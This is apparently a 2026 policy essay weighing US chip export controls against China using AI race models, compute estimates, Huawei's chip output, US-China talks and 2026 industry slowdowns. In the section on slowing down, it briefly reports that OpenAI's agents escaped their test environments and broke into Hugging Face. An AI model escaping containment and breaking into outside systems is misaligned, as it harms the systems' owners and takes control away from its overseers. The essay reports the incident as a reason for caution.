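These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, or knows how much safety a laboratory gives up to finish a month earlier. The models can suggest the direction of the effect a policy might have, but even that depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI.

Most of these models have two competitors, but Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races going on at once, one between superpowers and one among a handful of companies. This matters for chip controls because in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on its gap with the team in second place, wherever that team is. Suppose an American laboratory leads the best Chinese one by 0.4 and another American one by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5 between all three. If the Chinese laboratory were its only rival, the leader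 would choose a safety level of 0.8, but with the American rival so close, it chooses 0.2. A larger lead over China would not change that level. Only a larger lead over the other American laboratory, less hostility between American companies or a rule that binds all of them would raise it.

Theorists also disagree about whether more competitors make a race worse. Armstrong and colleagues found that they usually do. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that two is the worst number of competitors if the prize is small compared with the disaster. In its model, the gain from cutting corners is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of competitors. This fraction is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.16 for five, because one careless step is less likely to decide a crowded race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and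 Polborn, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It assumed that companies divide a fixed pool of resources, and found that splitting the pool among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

In that paper's model, giving each company more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome either safer or more dangerous, depending on how many companies there are. With few companies, extra resources may leave more room for safety work, according to a UChicago Harris (2026) article about the paper. In that case, a chip shortage could slow Chinese developers and make them less careful. But the model is about resources across a whole industry, while export controls restrict only one country's companies.

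The 2013 model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also a poor fit. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's system can do harm too, partly because each state suffers less of the damage from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the least careful competitor determines everyone's risk, so calming officials in Washington achieves little if someone else is more reckless. This gives a different justification for chip controls, which might reduce the danger from a careless Chinese developer by limiting what it can build, even if no American laboratory uses the extra time well.

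Capabilities also change during a race, partly in response to the controls. China can make more of its own chips, and American companies may invest less in research if they lose Chinese customers, as Lawfare has argued. Measuring a lead in months can also be misleading. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower 12 months behind that copies known methods at twice the leader's original speed would need six months to catch a leader that had stopped.

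In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the leader uses its whole advantage to improve safety, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. Real governments want a wide margin, as Sullivan's 2022 speech showed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a company could credibly commit to caution, its rivals would slow down too, but being ahead doesn't create that commitment.

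Finally, these models assume that a race is already under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), like Ó hÉigeartaigh, rejects that assumption for the United States and China. If no race was under way, the controls had less danger to reduce and may have given Beijing a reason to start racing.

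## What happened after the chip controls

Someone who shares Open Philanthropy's fear of an AI catastrophe would want to know whether the United States has kept a lead under the chip controls, whether China has learned to do without American chips, whether the two governments can still cooperate on safety, and whether American developers have used their lead to be more careful. The evidence is strongest on the American lead and weakest on cooperation. Washington also kept changing the rules, so there was never one fixed policy to evaluate.

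### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that both calculate and exchange data quickly, so Nvidia made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, that exchange data more slowly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts about 790,000 of them in China from before October 2023. That month, a new rule changed the thresholds to cover these chips. In December 2024 the Biden administration blacklisted many more companies in China's chip industry, restricted more chipmaking machines, and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Its last rule, in January 2025, would have regulated sales of AI chips in most of the world to keep Chinese buyers from getting them through other countries.

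The Trump administration withdrew that last rule in May 2025. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under the earlier limits, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December it said it would license the much more powerful H200. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) lists the terms: exports to China can't exceed half of what American customers buy, sellers must check that the buyer isn't military, and the US government collects 25 percent of the price. Jake Sullivan called the decision to license the H200 "nuts." As of June 2026, Beijing had still not approved imports of the chip, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026).

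The latest tightening of the controls took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

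The officials who loosened the controls talked about a race as much as those who had imposed them. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, a few weeks after he signed the administration's AI action plan, *Winning the Race*. Sacks was also instrumental in efforts to dismantle export controls, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. When the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump responded with a burst of social media posts about winning. Leavy (2026) applauded the posts in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

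The officials who tightened the controls and those who loosened them differed mainly in how soon they expected extremely powerful AI. Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that decisions about the controls depend largely on whether AI progress will speed up toward superintelligence or level off. Brookings thought progress had leveled off, so it supported selling more chips. That premise held for about half a year. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

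### A large lead in chips, a small one in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, used satellite images to study a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much heat the cooling units on and around the buildings could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available to fill the space. Three of the four buildings suited to AI seemed to be running, and water vapor was rising from a cooling tower at one of them.

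They estimated that those three buildings had compute equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the model whose approaching launch had hurried the 2022 controls. That is about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still only an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

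The gap between the countries as a whole is smaller. *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay by the China analyst Dan Wang, puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The gap in new production is much wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, with Huawei's best chip about one-seventh as powerful.

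| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country, projected for the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| Hoover Institution | Total compute, 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | Total compute, 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 and Horinger, 2026 | 14 to 1 |
| Somala and Bye | Compute produced by Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25 to 1 |

CSIS's ratio is the lowest because it counts weak and strong chips equally. The last row differs from the national totals because much of China's compute comes from American chips. More than half of the 4.6 million chips in CSIS's count were versions that Nvidia had modified for Chinese customers.

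The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Wang thought American laboratories were six to nine months ahead, Brookings said "several months or more," and the Asia Society estimated two or three months. In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese researchers were telling them the gap was two or three years. So the American lead in models has shrunk under the controls, even though the lead in compute remains large.

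One reason is that no developer trains a model on a country's total compute. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027," points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. It estimates that Google had only about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, barely 1 percent. A government that pooled its country's chips could do better than its national share implies. CSIS likewise argued that China needs only enough chips in one place to keep one laboratory competitive, and judged that China could already match the leading clusters of the time, which had 100,000 chips.

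CSIS expected that approach to fail once training a leading model took millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. The hardware is growing faster than that. Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of more than a million H100s, and Horinger has nothing near that size. But the gap between US and Chinese models hasn't visibly widened so far.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two leads. It argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company with too few chips can still gather enough for one impressive model, but it will have fewer left for experiments, serving customers and running large numbers of AI agents. If that is right, comparing the best models understates the controls' effect, and China's disadvantage will grow as AI systems do more of the work. It also means that officials who hoped to keep Chinese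 models years behind have mostly failed.

### Controls, money and better algorithms

American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even without controls, because they spend more. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weakness to the export controls, which is fair because Huawei can't buy the best chipmaking machines. But that doesn't show that the controls explain the whole difference between Horinger and Colossus 2.

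A projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, helps separate the two causes. As Astral Codex Ten reports, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much. On these figures, money and other advantages account for the twofold lead, and the controls, even with smuggling, multiply it by about five.

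That multiple can be turned into time. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes:

ln 5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.35 years

So the controls may make a difference of around 16 months of growth in compute. This rough estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that China would buy all the chips on offer, and Beijing's slowness over the H200 suggests it would not. But the potential effect is large. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

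Better algorithms weaken the controls by letting developers get the same performance from fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such gains have made chips an unreliable chokepoint, and cites DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) reports that most Chinese models use a "mixture of experts," which activates only the parts of a model that a given question needs, and that DeepSeek introduced a way of compressing what a model must hold in memory. One leading Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, cost about $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25.

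Low prices don't prove low costs, though, and a less capable model has to be cheaper to attract customers. Alexander doubts that Chinese developers get more out of each chip than American ones do. He thinks researchers in both countries were already looking for efficiency as hard as they could, and that advances by one side quickly reach the other. In that case, better algorithms help China reach any given level of AI sooner, but they also help American laboratories advance beyond it. This makes the controls less effective at keeping dangerous abilities out of China, but does much less to undermine them as a way to preserve the American lead. The gap between the two countries' models may have narrowed simply because copying is easier than inventing. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work)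 or learn from its answers.

### China's effort to make its own

Carrick Flynn warned in 2020 that refusing to sell chips to China would build up its chip industry. Chinese companies now want more Huawei chips than Huawei can make. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling them abroad. The Chinese government is adding to the demand. According to Bresnick, it told data center operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to buy half their tools at home.

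Estimates of Huawei's output differ a lot. Bresnick cites a report that puts output of its newest chips at 750,000 in 2026, half of Somala and Bye's figure for all its AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei could get tens of millions of AI processors a year if it had all of that capacity.

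But Huawei's processors also need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects Chinese production to narrow the ratio to 11 to 1 by 2028, after which the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes the bigger problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, largely because SMIC can't buy the lithography machines that print the densest chips.

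This is good evidence for CSET's argument about chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn said lithography was the hardest thing for China to replace, and it still is. But the machines China already had were more useful than the early papers suggested. In 2022 SMIC made 7 nm chips with older lithography tools by printing each pattern in several passes. CSIS says this was well beyond what experts had thought possible.

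Chinese developers use Huawei's chips more for running models than for training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training on Chinese chips is harder to confirm. Zhipu says it trained a model on them, and Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim, among others. Epoch AI expected most developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented.

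Many Chinese companies get American chips illegally or abroad. City Journal reports that the hardware seized from a single smuggling operation is typically worth more than the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual enforcement budget. Bresnick writes that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in other countries, which the November 2026 rule restricts.

China's drive for chip independence seems to predate the controls, though critics think the controls caused it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay on American policy toward Chinese AI, says that even Eric Schmidt, who led the commission that recommended equipment controls, now basically admits that they sped up China's progress. Bresnick answers that Chinese leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have spent heavily on them since. He works at CSET and so has a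 reason to defend the policy, but the dates support him, because Made in China 2025 came out seven years before the October 2022 controls.

The loosening of 2025 partly tested whether American restrictions were the main cause of China's drive for self-reliance. If they were, an offer of better chips should have weakened the drive, but Beijing held up the H200 and kept the rules that favor domestic suppliers. Perhaps China would have wanted independence anyway, or perhaps, after three years of restrictions, nobody in Beijing trusts an American offer to last. Bresnick seems to accept a bit of both, since he writes that China knows Washington could cut it off at any time. The policy of self-reliance is older than the controls, but the controls probably added customers for domestic chips, because private companies that used to prefer Nvidia now have to care whether Huawei succeeds.

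### Talking to Beijing

The Cairo Review essay argues most directly that the controls damaged safety. It traces them to "compute governance," the idea that governments can manage dangerous AI by controlling the chips it needs. According to the essay, people in AI safety first meant this as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 it became a way to hold back China. The essay names CSET as an early driver of that change.

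The argument has two parts. First, no set of safety rules can work worldwide without China, and China won't join rules written by a government that is trying to cripple its AI industry. The essay adds that American blacklists make it harder for Chinese laboratories to attend international conferences. Second, many officials in Washington now believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage. If Beijing comes to believe this too, it may attack American data centers or move against Taiwan before the United States builds AGI. The essay recommends regular talks about AGI between the two governments, places for Chinese companies in industry safety groups, and looser controls on chips for running models as a gesture of good faith.

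The record of talks only partly fits this. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened the controls. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the essay itself, the international safety process made much progress in the 18 months after Bletchley, while the controls were getting stricter. China also signed the closing statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign.

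However, these agreements were modest, and the Geneva meeting did not lead to a regular series. The essay quotes no Chinese official who refused to cooperate because of the controls, which would be the most useful evidence. The closest example is from September 2026, when China's foreign ministry dismissed American AI companies' call for a slowdown as "fearmongering." Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute the ministry's response partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. They doubt this position is permanent and think Beijing might change its mind if Chinese companies' models began to show catastrophic risks.

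Later the same month, Trump hosted Xi for a state visit with AI on the agenda, and the White House announced a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. The hotline is a small example of the cooperation that the essay said was slipping away. It came after the Trump administration had relaxed the controls, which a critic could take as support for relaxing them further. But Bresnick thinks the administration relaxed them because China had threatened to withhold rare earth minerals, so relations may have improved more because of Chinese pressure than American goodwill.

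The most interesting reply to the essay also relies on pressure. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that a deal to slow AI down is worth having, and that China won't accept one that leaves it in second place for good. But Salib concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Chip controls could supply that threat, since they slow a rival's AI development, but Washington could bargain with them only if it were willing to lift them. So far it has traded them for money and minerals, not promises about safety.

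The controls have probably made Beijing more suspicious of American safety proposals, which is a real drawback, but there is little sign that they prevented an otherwise achievable agreement. Neither government has shown much interest in binding limits on its own companies, and that would be true even without the dispute over chips.

### Slowing down in 2026

Karnofsky's case for a lead was that it would let the country in front be careful. There is no clear example of this for most of the period since 2022. American companies released better models as quickly as they could, mainly in competition with one another.

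Fear of what AI systems were doing prompted the first serious moves toward caution, in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In his September essay, Amodei gave this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused some of its work and canceled a release. Parrack describes these as setbacks that safety failures forced on the company, rather than choices it made because China was far behind.

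On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He did connect caution with the US lead over China, but more as a reason the country could be cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes him as arguing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls," and Mowshowitz notes his support for three bills on chips.

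This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument, because the head of a leading laboratory is asking for a slowdown and says the lead makes one possible. A company whose Chinese rivals had just caught up would find it much harder to say that. But Amodei also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from those rivals, and Anthropic has long held that democracies must stay ahead. In its 2026 paper on the subject, Anthropic described the main task of the United States as not squandering its advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei never explains which abilities the lead is in, how large it has to be, or how a slightly better model leads to military dominance.

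The amount of caution is also small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic's other research continues. If American models are six to nine months ahead, the delay uses up about 1 percent of the lead. A second measure, which could matter more, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

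Lifland and Parrack disagree about how much the United States can slow down without falling behind China. Parrack argues that the lead that matters is in compute. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks could make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore use part of its compute for safety and still keep pace. At the national level, suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9 units. If an American laboratory matches that half unit, the United States still has 8.5 units for everything else, against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack's argument depends on the chip controls continuing to work, and he treats their failure as one of the main objections.

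Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. On that view, the hotline matters more than Horinger, because no realistic lead could replace an agreement with China. A pause might still persuade Beijing that Washington is serious.

Either way, someone still has to decide to slow down. Leicht and Singer noted in September that Trump wasn't interested in pacing AI and that some developers didn't support it. The controls have given the United States room to develop AI more carefully, but almost nobody has been required to do so.

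### What safety rules would cost

In 2025, Alexander estimated how much of the US lead ordinary safety rules would use up. He considered bills such as California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and report the results. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and he assumed the same work would cost a large company $25 million. Training OpenAI's next major model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost.

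People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits. With a tenfold advantage in compute, the United States could then train a model this much larger than China's best:

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times

At the growth rate Emberson measured, a 2 percent loss of compute amounts to a delay of about six days. Smuggling and open sales of advanced chips would each shrink the US lead by far more. Alexander pointed out that some people who opposed safety rules for fear of losing to China also favored selling it chips.

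He even doubted that safety rules would reduce the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and safety advocates want chips that reveal their location, which would make smuggling harder. Both would help keep American technology out of China.

The arithmetic is convincing for the laws he had in mind, but it doesn't cover what Amodei and Lifland were discussing a year later. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. Two months is a much larger share of a six-to-nine-month lead, and a government that adopted the waiting period would have to decide how much of its lead to give up.
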